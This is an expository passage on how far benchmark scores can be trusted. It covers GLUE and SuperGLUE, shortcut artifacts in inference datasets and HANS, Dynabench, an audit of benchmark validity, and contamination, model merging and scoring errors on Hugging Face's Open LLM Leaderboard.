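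Few laboratories can run 1,500 trials per model, so Herel and Mikolov (2023), in *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling*, suggest a check that takes less compute. Researchers would publish the probabilities their model assigns to the validation and test data, and anyone could then average them with those of existing models. If the combination predicts better than the existing models alone, the new model has learned something they hadn't, even if it doesn't set a record on its own. Averaging two training runs of the same model often helps a little too, so the new model should improve the average more than a second run of the old one would.

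## Does a higher score mean more ability? The evidence from GLUE

Even if a gain holds up under repeated runs, equal tuning and a fair baseline, it may show only that a model has become better at the test. A higher score is evidence of more ability only if the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is named after. The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) is a useful case because models passed its human score in little more than a year, and researchers then looked closely at what those models had learned.

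### Nine tasks and one average

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) draws its nine tasks from existing datasets. It includes some with very little training data, to reward models that carry knowledge from one task to another. Every task counts equally towards the average score. The table compares people with the best model of May 2019, a variant of Google's BERT called BigBird. Where a task has two scoring rules, the table shows their average.

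| Task | What the model must judge | Training examples | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 | 66.4 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 67,000 | 97.8 | 95.6 |
| MRPC | Whether two news sentences mean the same | 3,700 | 83.6 | 89.7 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 7,000 | 92.7 | 89.3 |
| QQP | Whether two questions ask the same thing | 364,000 | 70.0 | 81.2 |
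| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 393,000 | 92.4 | 87.7 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 108,000 | 91.2 | 95.8 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 2,500 | 93.6 | 85.1 |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 634 | 95.9 | 65.1 |
| **Average** | | | **87.1** | **83.9** |

The human scores come from Nangia and Bowman's *Human vs. Muppet* (2019). They gave crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, and took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 test items. People scored far below the model on QQP, probably because the model had 364,000 examples to learn from of which questions the dataset treats as the same. When Nangia and Bowman kept only the items on which all five workers agreed, people's lead over the original BERT grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. They call the human score of 87.1 a conservative estimate,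 and a careful reader could clearly score higher.

The best score was 70.0 when GLUE launched. It reached 83.9 by 24 May 2019 and 88.4 by early July, the first time a model scored above the human average. By January 2022 the record was 91.3, according to *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (2023).

The date of the overtaking depends heavily on one task, WNLI, which has only 146 test examples. Without it, the best model would already have led in May, by 86.2 to 85.9. Researchers then found a way to generate extra training examples for WNLI, and the best score on it rose from 65.1 to 90.4, which adds 2.8 points to the nine-task average.

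GLUE also came with 1,100 handmade sentence pairs that test particular points of logic and grammar, such as double negation. Results on this diagnostic set don't affect a model's rank. When models passed the human average on the main tasks, the best model result on the diagnostic set was 0.42, compared with 0.80 for humans, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### SuperGLUE lasts 19 months

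Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) had GLUE's replacement, *SuperGLUE*, ready before models beat GLUE. It kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and added six more, including reading comprehension and questions about cause and effect. People averaged 89.8 on the new benchmark, and the best version of BERT averaged 71.5. The researchers expected the gaps between people and models to be hard to close.

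On 29 December 2020, a single Microsoft model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 89.9. A week later, a combination of several such models scored 90.3, as *DeBERTa* (2020) reports. The record had reached 91.3 by the end of 2022, according to *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (2022).

Once again, a single task decided who had the higher average. DeBERTa was behind people on five of the eight tasks but nine points ahead on MultiRC, where a question about a paragraph can have several right answers. Without MultiRC, people would have led by 93.1 to 91.9. The human scores are also shaky. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) objects that some of them rest on five crowdworkers' votes on only 100 test items, and with so few items, statistical noise alone could be larger than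 a lead of a tenth of a point.

### Answering without reading the question

MNLI and several other tasks in the two benchmarks are forms of natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so the correct label is entailment. The label for "The pets are sitting on a couch" would be contradiction, and the label for "The dogs are chasing a stick" would be neutral, because the dogs may or may not be chasing one.

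This example comes from the instructions for SNLI, an older inference dataset. For both SNLI and MNLI, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Workers who write thousands of sentences fall into habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that workers often wrote a contradiction by adding "no" or "nobody", or by saying that someone was asleep. For entailment they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral they added a purpose or a reason, which made those sentences longer.

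Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it could not have been doing inference, but it got 67.0% right on SNLI and 53.9% and 52.3% on MNLI's two test sets. Always choosing the most common label would get about 35%.

To measure how heavily stronger models relied on the same clues, the researchers divided each test set into easy examples, which the classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 77.0% on one of the full MNLI test sets, 87.6% on its easy examples and 64.1% on its hard ones. The hard score probably understates the models' ability somewhat, because the hard examples are those whose wording points to a wrong answer. But 64.1% is still far above chance, so the model was using some information from the premise.

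The three models also kept the same order on the hard examples, and the gap between first and last grew from 5.0 points to 8.3. Their ranking was sound even though their scores were inflated, as Hardt's defence of benchmarks would predict.

### When word overlap misleads

A model given both sentences can still take a shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models answered "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. MNLI's training data would encourage this, because the rule gives the right answer for 2,158 of the 2,419 examples it applies to.

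They built a test called HANS from templates, with 30,000 sentence pairs. The rule is right for half of them and wrong for the other half, and chance is 50%. Then they tested four models that had learned inference from MNLI. BERT, the strongest, scored 84.1% on MNLI's own test. These are its average results on HANS:

| What the hypothesis copies from the premise | A pair for which the rule fails | BERT when the rule is right | BERT when the rule is wrong |
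|---|---|---|---|
| The words, in another order | The judge called the lawyer. / The lawyer called the judge. | 95% | 16% |
| A run of neighbouring words | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| A complete clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 100% | 16% |

BERT got none of the simple subject-object swaps right, such as the one with the judge and the lawyer. The other three models scored close to zero on nearly everything that contradicted the rule. Crowdworkers scored only 76% on the test, whose sentences are a little odd, but they did equally well on both halves. Three linguists averaged 97%.

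McCoy and colleagues also retrained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples in the style of HANS. It then did very well on HANS, while its MNLI score barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. This is strong evidence against MNLI as a measure of ability, because the two versions of BERT scored almost the same even though only the retrained one could tell who called whom. It is less certain how much the retrained model had learned. When McCoy and colleagues left some types of sentence out of the extra training, BERT did well on some of the missing types but got others entirely wrong.

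Later models do better, but some still rely on the shortcut. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a model about 350 times the size of DeBERTa that did barely better than chance on HANS, but much better once its developers put worked examples in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, was right on 98.9% of the pairs where the shortcut works and 42.3% of those where it fails, according to *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026). After ordinary training, BERT scores between 1% and 10% on the pairs where the shortcut fails. The best corrective method in *UNMASK* (2026) raised that to between 19% and 55%, depending on the type of overlap.

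*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested GPT-4 on a wider range of shortcuts. GPT-4 scored 85.6% on ordinary inference examples and from 54.3% to 100% on sets that each targeted one shortcut. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, its lowest score rose to 66.0%. All these models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, which probably rely less on such shortcuts, but results for older and smaller models can't show whether they do.

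People who build inference datasets now check for shortcuts themselves. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset on Southeast Asian culture, reports that guessing labels from word overlap alone scored 57% on the unfiltered examples and 40% on the hard version that was released. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) repeats the hypothesis-only test on a new Hebrew dataset. Replacing crowdworkers with language models does not solve the problem, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar giveaways in hypotheses that models had written. Outside inference, researchers have found answer-only clues in TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

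### What the GLUE race produced

A defender of leaderboards can accept all of this and still argue that a benchmark's purpose is to help a field choose between methods, and that GLUE did this very well. The models that raised the top scores used pretraining, which means they learned from large amounts of unlabelled text before being adapted to each task. OpenAI's first GPT scored 72.8 and BERT about 80, while the best system without this kind of pretraining scored 63.7. Wang and colleagues point out that the developers of both models used GLUE to test and showcase them. Pretraining proved useful well beyond GLUE's nine sentence tasks, and today's chatbots depend on it.

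It also did so partly by design. RTE has only 2,500 training examples, so a method that learns each task from scratch is unlikely to do well on it. The best score there rose from about 56%, close to guessing, to 86.3% as pretraining improved. Even HANS offers some support, since BERT had the highest MNLI score of the four models and, despite its failures, the best overall record when word overlap was misleading. But the models' rankings on the two tests matched only loosely. SPINN, which uses each sentence's grammatical structure, had the lowest MNLI score but came second on the misleading pairs.

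It is harder to show that the race caused the success. OpenAI and Google had their own reasons to pretrain on text, and they might have continued without GLUE. The rankings also seem to have been a poor guide to what to try next. GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model from 2020, took instructions and examples from a prompt instead of being retrained for each task. With one example per task, it averaged 68.9 on SuperGLUE, more than 20 points below the retrained DeBERTa. Anyone choosing a research direction by that leaderboard would have passed over prompting, which is now the usual way to use a language model.

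*BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) reports that DeBERTa, prompted in the same way as GPT-3, scored 68.4 with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. So the model that won SuperGLUE had a more general ability than its developers had advertised. This supports the claim that the race produced useful models, but casts doubt on whether the leaderboard measured what was useful about them.

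### Four demands on a benchmark

Samuel Bowman helped create SNLI, MNLI, GLUE and SuperGLUE, and also helped expose the clues in SNLI's hypotheses. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) call benchmarking in their field broken. They set out four criteria and think no benchmark for a broad and difficult language task met them all.

A benchmark must first be valid, meaning that a clearly better score is strong evidence that a model is better at the task. The test therefore has to cover the full range of relevant language and leave no shortcut to a near-human score. The labels must also be reliable. Some labels are careless mistakes, but people can also reasonably disagree, for instance about whether someone who ate a burrito ate a sandwich. A model trained on thousands of labels can learn to predict the typical labeller's answer,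 and so outscore people who are just giving their own opinion.

The third criterion is statistical power, which becomes very expensive as models approach a perfect score. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of a model's errors as going from 80% to 81%, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many examples. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a simple inference dataset of 500,000 examples, each labelled by ten people, would cost over $1 million. Finally, a benchmark should not reward social bias. Bowman and Dahl suggest separate bias tests alongside the main score, and note that most papers reporting SuperGLUE results left out the bias score the benchmark already computed.

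A popular alternative in 2021 was to collect test examples adversarially, keeping the ones that a current model gets wrong. This guarantees a hard test but, Bowman and Dahl argue, not necessarily a good one. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly but miss a different ten. If the benchmark consists of the ten questions that the first model missed, the first model scores 0% and the second 100%, although they are equally good. Developers would have a reason to make their models different from the one used to select the questions, whether or not they were better. The benchmark would also leave out whatever the first model had already mastered, so it wouldn't detect if a later model lost that skill.

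### Dynabench's answer

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) presented a website for collecting examples that fool models. Someone writes an example that they hope will fool a model and sees the model's answer at once. Other people then check that the example is fair. Developers train a stronger model on the results for the next round. On an earlier inference dataset made this way, models that scored over 90% on SNLI and MNLI scored no higher than 50% on the second and third rounds.

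Kiela and colleagues discuss much the same objections as Bowman and Dahl, though without naming them, and concede a good deal. They call unnatural data "a real risk", and an earlier study found that training only on adversarial questions made a model worse at ordinary ones. They propose mixing the two kinds of data. To keep the examples from depending on one model's weaknesses, they would have people try to fool several different models at once. They would also test new models on every earlier round and on good fixed benchmarks, to detect forgotten skills. They admit that they have no guarantee for models that don't exist yet, but hope that a varied group of today's models is close enough.

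These measures would catch the second model in the example above, because it would also have to answer the 90 ordinary questions. But then the adversarial questions supplement a conventional benchmark rather than replace it, which is close to the position of Bowman and Dahl, who would also welcome occasional adversarial competitions. The two groups still disagree about purpose. Bowman and Dahl want a fair measure of how well a model does a task overall, while Kiela and colleagues care more about the worst case, since that is what matters once a critical system is in public use.

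The best evidence for Dynabench is about training. After four rounds of people trying to trick a hate-speech detector, the final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and beat the models that HateCheck's creators had tried. Dynabench's inference examples cost about $1.00 each, compared with $0.50 for SNLI's and $0.64 for MNLI's, but they could work out cheaper if the test lasts longer.

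### An audit of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Measuring what Matters* that GLUE's problems were not confined to early benchmarks. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and had 29 experts examine them.

Of these papers, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to test. Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, as with "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all the papers offered a definition that most researchers would accept. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Only 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The experts agreed only moderately on the papers that two of them read, but the figure for statistics is too low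 for a few disputed cases to matter. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published on their own.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

- define the ability precisely, and score its parts separately
- remove other demands, such as a difficult answer format
- choose examples that represent the whole task
- explain the limits of any reused data
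- check for contamination and keep some examples private
- report uncertainty when comparing models
- study the errors that models make
- argue openly that the test is valid

They use the AIME, a school mathematics competition, to show why the choice of examples matters. Students take it without calculators, so the problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle large numbers. They also apply the list to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They find it generally valid as a test of school arithmetic and doubt it only as a measure of logical reasoning.

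A checklist like this would have improved many of the 445 benchmarks, but it can't replace experiments. SNLI had a clear definition of entailment and hundreds of thousands of examples, and several models had published scores above 84% on it. Researchers found its weakness by hiding the premises from a model.

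## Merged and contaminated models on the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard

GLUE's organisers kept its test labels private, so nobody could train a model on the answers. Many tests later used for larger language models have public answers, which sometimes appear in training data. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked thousands of openly available models on such tests between 2023 and 2025. Its users and staff argued publicly about suspicious entries, leaving an unusually detailed record of how contamination spreads.

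### Why Hugging Face started the board

In 2023 a research team at Hugging Face wanted to compare several published models and found their scores nearly impossible to reproduce. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, developers had released scores without the code that produced them, and in most cases had picked prompts and settings that gave their own model the best chance. The team therefore began running the tests itself, giving every model the same questions in the same order.

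Anyone could submit an open model. Hugging Face tested it with public software, using spare time on its own computing cluster, so submission was free. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that submitters could not change a result once it was public, which made it harder to report only good results.

By early 2024 a model's rank depended on its average score on six tests. ARC has school science questions, GSM8K has school arithmetic problems, and MMLU has exam questions. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most likely continuation of a short passage. TruthfulQA, which some researchers treat as a safety test, checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Winogrande has puzzles like "The cup didn't fit in the box because it was too big", where the model has to work out which object was too big.

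More than two million people visited the leaderboard in ten months, and about 300,000 a month took part through submissions and discussions. The first version tested about 7,500 models, and Hugging Face reports a total of over 11,000 for both versions.

The leaderboard directly addressed the problem of weak baselines, because developers could not give a rival's model worse settings than their own. It also gave thousands of hobbyists a ranking to compete in, and most could not afford to train a large model.

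### Adding models together

Hobbyists usually start from a base model that a company has already trained, such as Mistral 7B, which has about 7 billion weights, or parameters. They fine-tune it, meaning that they train it a little further on examples of what they want it to do. Model merging combines the weights of several trained models into one without further training. In the method called task arithmetic, as Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, write it, the merged model's weights are

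$$\theta_M = \theta_{\text{PRE}} + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\theta_k - \theta_{\text{PRE}}),$$

where $\theta_{\text{PRE}}$ stands for the weights of the base model and $\theta_k$ for those of the $k$-th fine-tuned model. The difference in brackets is what fine-tuning changed. The formula adds up the changes, multiplies them by a scaling factor $\lambda$ and applies the result to the base model.

Suppose a model had only two weights, and two people fine-tuned it, one for mathematics and one for conversation.

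| Model | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mathematics model | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Conversation model | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Merged model, λ = 1 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Merged model, λ = 0.5 | 1.15 | 2.35 |

Both people raised the second weight, so their changes add up. They moved the first weight in opposite directions, so the conversation model's change cancels a quarter of the mathematics model's. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the result is the average of the two models.

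Real changes are far smaller, typically less than 0.002 per weight, and most are redundant. Yu and colleagues' own technique, DARE, exploits this by setting a random share $p$ of each model's changes to zero and dividing the rest by $1-p$. If $p$ is 0.5, a change of 0.4 becomes either 0 or 0.8, so it is still 0.4 on average. They could often discard 90% of the changes with little effect on a model's scores, which leaves fewer places where two models' changes can interfere.

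Merging sometimes works very well. Yu and colleagues merged two models: a 13-billion-weight model that followed instructions well but solved only 2.2% of GSM8K's problems, and a mathematics model that solved 64.2%. The merged model solved 66.3% and followed instructions as well as the first model. Merging the same mathematics model with a programming model worked badly. The merged model solved 10.4% of a set of programming problems, while the programming model alone solved 23.8%.

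Merging was a cheap way to try to climb the leaderboard. It needs no training data, and a free program called mergekit can do it on an ordinary processor. A user could merge two of the leading models without knowing what data they had been trained on, then submit the result for Hugging Face to test at its own expense. The low cost also encouraged people to submit many merges, and the top score among many equally good entries always overstates how good that entry is.

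### TruthfulQA questions in the training data

UltraFeedback and Nectar are preference datasets, which contain prompts with better and worse answers. Developers use them to teach a model which answers people prefer. In December 2023 a user of the leaderboard warned, in *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, that both included prompts from TruthfulQA. Someone had already reported the problem in UltraFeedback, but by then it affected many of the highest-scoring 7B models.

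Another user looked up the ancestry of models in the top 20 and listed ten that seemed to descend from one of the two datasets. LeoScorpius was trained on Nectar, Trinity was a merge that included LeoScorpius, go-bruins-v2.1.1 was based on Trinity, and GreenNodeLM-v3olet contained go-bruins. Three models therefore stood between GreenNodeLM and the TruthfulQA prompts, and its developers may never have heard of Nectar. One participant had just submitted a merge of go-bruins with another model and asked how to keep it off the leaderboard. Another had found merges of merges that combined eight or more models.

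The list wrongly included SOLAR and a model based on it. The company Upstage had trained SOLAR on a copy of UltraFeedback with the TruthfulQA prompts removed. A Hugging Face employee ran a detection tool on the suspected models and confirmed contamination on at least TruthfulQA. Hugging Face flagged the affected models and began hiding flagged models by default.

Much of this could happen without anyone meaning to cheat, because preference datasets are large and few people read them through before using them. But the leaderboard helped the contamination spread, because TruthfulQA prompts in the training data raised a model's score, and people chose high-scoring models to merge.

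Nobody in the discussion measured how much the scores had risen. One user guessed that go-bruins should have averaged about 66 instead of 75, and reported that it got nearly all of their hard questions wrong, while Mixtral, a larger model that ranked below it with 72.6, got most of them right. Other users liked the contaminated models. One who played fantasy games preferred go-bruins to every other model they had tried, including some several times its size, and another praised its grasp of humour. These opinions are compatible, since preference data can make a model more enjoyable to talk to without improving its reasoning. However, users could not tell from a single average which of the two had improved.

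### Garrulus, Turdus and a claim of first place

In early 2024 Daniel Devatman Hromada, who published models under the name udkai, slightly altered about 1,200 Winograd puzzles and used them to fine-tune the model leading the board at the time. He called the result Garrulus. He trained it with direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to give the rejected one.

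He explained this when another user questioned him (fblgit, in *so whats the hypothesis?*), and he later published the data. The puzzles were close to Winogrande's, so a higher Winogrande score was expected, but three other scores had apparently also gone up. Hromada suggested that the puzzles might have improved how the model keeps track of what words refer to, or that the training might exploit how the testing software scores answers. Only the first would make it a better model. To find out which was right, a participant sensibly proposed training the same model on an equal number of new puzzles of the same type and seeing whether ARC improves as much. Nobody in the discussion reported trying it.

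Hugging Face flagged Garrulus. In *flagged udkai/Garrulus (academic purposes)*, Hromada asked whether it still counts as contamination if training on data related to one test raises scores on three others. A maintainer replied that training on test questions is contamination even if they are reworded, for example by changing "3" to "three", but that a gain from unrelated data is transfer learning and legitimate. The distinction is sensible, but by that standard Garrulus was contaminated on one test and possibly improved on others, and the leaderboard ranked it by its average score across all of them.

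Hromada's second model, Turdus, was trained on the puzzles once instead of twice. In the model card, udkai describes it as less contaminated and asks readers to consider its other five scores before flagging it. Compared with the model it started from, Turdus gained 2.0 points on ARC, 1.0 on HellaSwag and 1.5 on TruthfulQA, but lost 0.3 on MMLU and 3.0 on GSM8K. The average of the five rose by only 0.2 points, too little to show that the model had improved overall.

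Other people had already begun merging both models. MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, listed several of the resulting models, including a merge of a merge, and reported that every 7B model ranked above NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated. Hugging Face flagged the listed models. A new user who had been reporting models complained that the site let them post only once a day.

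Turdus also appears in the ICML paper by Yu and colleagues. Its abstract reports a merged model that ranked first among 7B models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Yu and colleagues made two such merges. They built supermario_v1 from Turdus and NeuralBeagle14-7B, and supermario_v2 from WildMarcoroni-Variant1-7B and WestSeverus-7B-DPO-v2. The table compares both merges with Turdus and Beagle14-7B. Yu and colleagues used Beagle14-7B's scores in place of Turdus's, which they could not get from the leaderboard. They describe Beagle14-7B as Turdus's ancestor, although the model card names a different ancestor.

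| Test | Turdus | Beagle14-7B | supermario_v1 | supermario_v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 73.38 | 72.95 | 73.72 | 72.95 |
| HellaSwag | 88.56 | 87.95 | 88.71 | 88.53 |
| MMLU | 64.52 | 64.70 | 64.57 | 64.99 |
| TruthfulQA | 67.11 | 68.88 | 68.23 | 71.22 |
| GSM8K | 67.70 | 71.42 | 68.23 | 71.34 |
| Winogrande | 86.66 | 82.64 | 85.64 | 83.90 |
| **Average of all six** | **74.66** | **74.76** | **74.85** | **75.49** |
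| Average without Winogrande | 72.25 | 73.18 | 72.69 | 73.81 |

The merge that ranked first as of 28 January 2024, supermario_v2, did not use Turdus. The claim of first place therefore doesn't depend on the altered Winograd puzzles. Yu and colleagues don't trace the ancestry of the two models merged into supermario_v2, so their paper doesn't show whether it inherited contamination from elsewhere.

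Yu and colleagues present both merges as better than the models they came from. But supermario_v1, the merge that includes Turdus, beats Beagle14-7B by only 0.09 points, and that lead depends entirely on Winogrande, whose puzzles Turdus had been trained on. Without Winogrande, supermario_v1 is half a point behind.

The winner, supermario_v2, scored only 0.2 points higher than WestSeverus, one of the two models merged to make it, which averaged 75.29. The six tests range from 817 questions to about 14,000, so a model's average has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points. The standard error of the difference between two closely related models is smaller, but 0.2 points is still weak evidence that merging had produced a better model.

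### Detecting contamination

Most detection methods rely on the fact that a model finds familiar text easier to predict. A simple version compares the suspect model $M$ with a reference model $R$ that has probably not seen the test. For a question consisting of the words $w_1, \dots, w_T$, it computes

$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log p_M(w_t \mid w_{<t}) - \log p_R(w_t \mid w_{<t})\big],$$

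where $p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$ is the probability a model gives to each word after reading the words before it. If the suspect gives every word a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives 0.2, $d$ is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. If $d$ is close to zero on new questions of the same kind, the suspect has probably seen the old ones.

Hugging Face's staff could not easily check every model on the leaderboard, as users had asked them to. Their tool needed the probabilities behind each answer, which they had not saved, so they would have had to run thousands of models again. It also needed a suitable reference model, and choosing one required knowing something about the tested model's ancestry. One user suggested making developers declare their models' ancestry, so that staff could test a few common ancestors instead of all their descendants. Hugging Face was already working on a way to record ancestry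 for merged models. Its staff described detection as an open research problem and relied on users to report suspicious models in the meantime.

A more direct approach is to write new questions, as *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues, 2024) did for GSM8K. Its new test, GSM1k, has more than a thousand problems matched to GSM8K's in number of steps, size of answers and how often people solve them. A model that has learned school arithmetic should do about equally well on both. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and in several model families nearly every size did worse. The leading models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's questions tended to drop more, but the relationship was moderate, so memorisation probably explains only part of the gap.

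All the models could still solve many problems they had never seen, so their ability was real even though contamination had inflated their scores. The inflation was small for the best-known models. But a few points are enough to decide a ranking in which the leaders are tenths of a point apart. GSM1k was also mainly used to test models from established developers, not the merged models at the top of Hugging Face's leaderboard, where contamination may well have been worse.

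### Practising for the exam

A developer can also raise a model's score without training it on any test questions. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, so a model that has practised on other multiple-choice exams has an advantage. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt, 2024) calls this "training on the test task". The paper doesn't treat it as misconduct, because preparing a model for the work it will do is reasonable. But Hardt distrusts rankings of today's language models partly because some models have practised more than others, and the paper tests his remedy.

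Researchers divided about 50 base models into those from before and after November 2023 and compared models trained with similar amounts of computing power. The newer models scored several points higher on MMLU and well over ten points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same large set of practice questions for each test, and the newer models' advantage almost disappeared.

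The researchers also tested the models on ARC and HellaSwag. In the usual format, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, newer models did not clearly outperform older ones trained with similar computing power. They did when the same questions were presented as multiple-choice items in the style of MMLU, but giving all the models the same preparatory training removed this advantage too. The newer models apparently did better because they were more adept at multiple-choice tests, not because they knew more science.

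This experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison of dates, but it applies only to progress at a fixed amount of computing power. Models that used more computing power still did better after all the models had been prepared for the test, so test preparation can't explain all the improvement of those years. The study also covers only base models of up to about 70 billion weights and stops in 2024, before the large gains from training models to reason at length.

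### New tests in 2024

Neither remedy suited the Hugging Face leaderboard. Fine-tuning thousands of models on the same practice questions would have been far too expensive, and private questions would have conflicted with Hugging Face's promise that anyone could reproduce the results. In June 2024, Hugging Face instead replaced all six tests with harder ones.

Hugging Face identified three problems with the leaderboard's tests. Models had reached the level of an average person on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, so these tests were saturated. Some fine-tuning datasets contained GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The tests also had errors. Some of MMLU's listed answers were wrong, and on GSM8K the software treated a colon as the end of a model's reply, which cut off models that introduced their working with one. Several models from the company 01.AI had scored zero on GSM8K for reasons like this but turned out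 to be decent at mathematics.

The new tests were MMLU-Pro, a cleaned-up MMLU with ten options per question instead of four; GPQA, science questions written by experts; MuSR, which includes long murder mysteries; the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems; IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about format; and BIG-Bench Hard, 23 varied reasoning tasks. Only GPQA restricted access to its questions to limit contamination.

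Hugging Face also changed how it computed the average. If random guessing earns $b$ points out of 100 on a test, a raw score of $s$ becomes

$$100 \times \frac{s-b}{100-b},$$

and scores below chance count as zero. Suppose model A scores 0 on a test with written answers and 52 on a test with two options per question, while model B scores 10 and 40. Their raw averages are 26 and 25, so A leads. But guessing earns 50 on the second test, so A's 52 becomes 4 and B's 40 becomes 0. The new averages are 2 for A and 5 for B. This is fairer, since A had shown hardly any ability on either test.

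Hugging Face also changed the order in which it tested models. The old board had tested them in the order they arrived, which favoured people who submitted many variants at once. Some of its top entries were the product of more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning and merging, and few people used them. For the new board, Hugging Face and its users drew up a list of "maintainer's choice" models from established developers. Hugging Face gave these priority and let users vote on the rest.

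In the first new ranking, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct came first with 43.0, well ahead of Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct in second with 36.7, and companies had made all of the top ten models. Hugging Face had started by testing the models on its own list, so this doesn't prove that the hobbyists' merges were worthless. Five of the leading models on the old board kept roughly the same position. As with ImageNet, the scores fell much more than the ranking changed, at least among models from large developers.

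### Correct answers marked wrong

In its report on the relaunched board's new tests, Hugging Face noted that models tuned for conversation often did worse on MATH than their base models, and inferred that some of this tuning might damage mathematical ability. Later a user asked about the strangely low mathematics score of a new Qwen model (SandInTheDunes, in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*). Someone who had read the model's raw answers had found that the board counted some correct ones as invalid. The maintainers replied that the model did not follow the format of the worked examples in the prompt.

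The software looked for one exact sentence, "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." A model that ended its response with "So it's 1/9" got no credit. Even when a model used the required sentence, the software could fail to read a percentage, an interval or a matrix, and it treated 0.333333 as different from 1/3 and "k = 1" as different from 1.

Hugging Face wrote a better answer checker and used it in February 2025 to rescore all 3,751 models submitted since the relaunch (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025). The new checker credited models with solving an average of 61 more of the 1,324 problems, which raised the average score by 4.66 points. The mathematics scores of Qwen models more than doubled. Those of DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models usually put their answers in a box that the old checker could not read.

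Because the increase depended on how each model family wrote its answers, nearly all of the top 20 in mathematics changed. The first four places in the overall ranking stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more. At least part of the damage that Hugging Face had blamed on conversational tuning therefore came from a scoring error. For eight months, the mathematics scores had depended partly on whether models copied a phrase, which made the ranking wrong even without cheating.

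### Whether merging made models better

In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested what merging achieves without a leaderboard selecting the best-scoring merges. They took four base models from the Llama and Qwen families and 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each. They merged random groups of 2 to 12 versions, trying 15 groups for most sizes, and evaluated the merged models on 16 tests, many of which had appeared on Hugging Face's board.

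Of the six merging methods compared, only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest, reliably beat both the base model and the best of the fine-tuned versions. It needed a moderate number of versions to do so, and the average gain was generally under 1%. The more sophisticated methods mostly performed close to the base model.

This suggests that most merges of arbitrary models add little. Some of the leaderboard gains could still be real, because people there chose which models to merge and tried many combinations, while Hitit and colleagues chose models at random and reported averages. Careful choice can help, as it did when Yu and colleagues combined instruction and mathematics models. But choosing by score also favors merges that were lucky or contaminated, and a real gain of less than 1% is hard to distinguish from the effects of luck or contamination.

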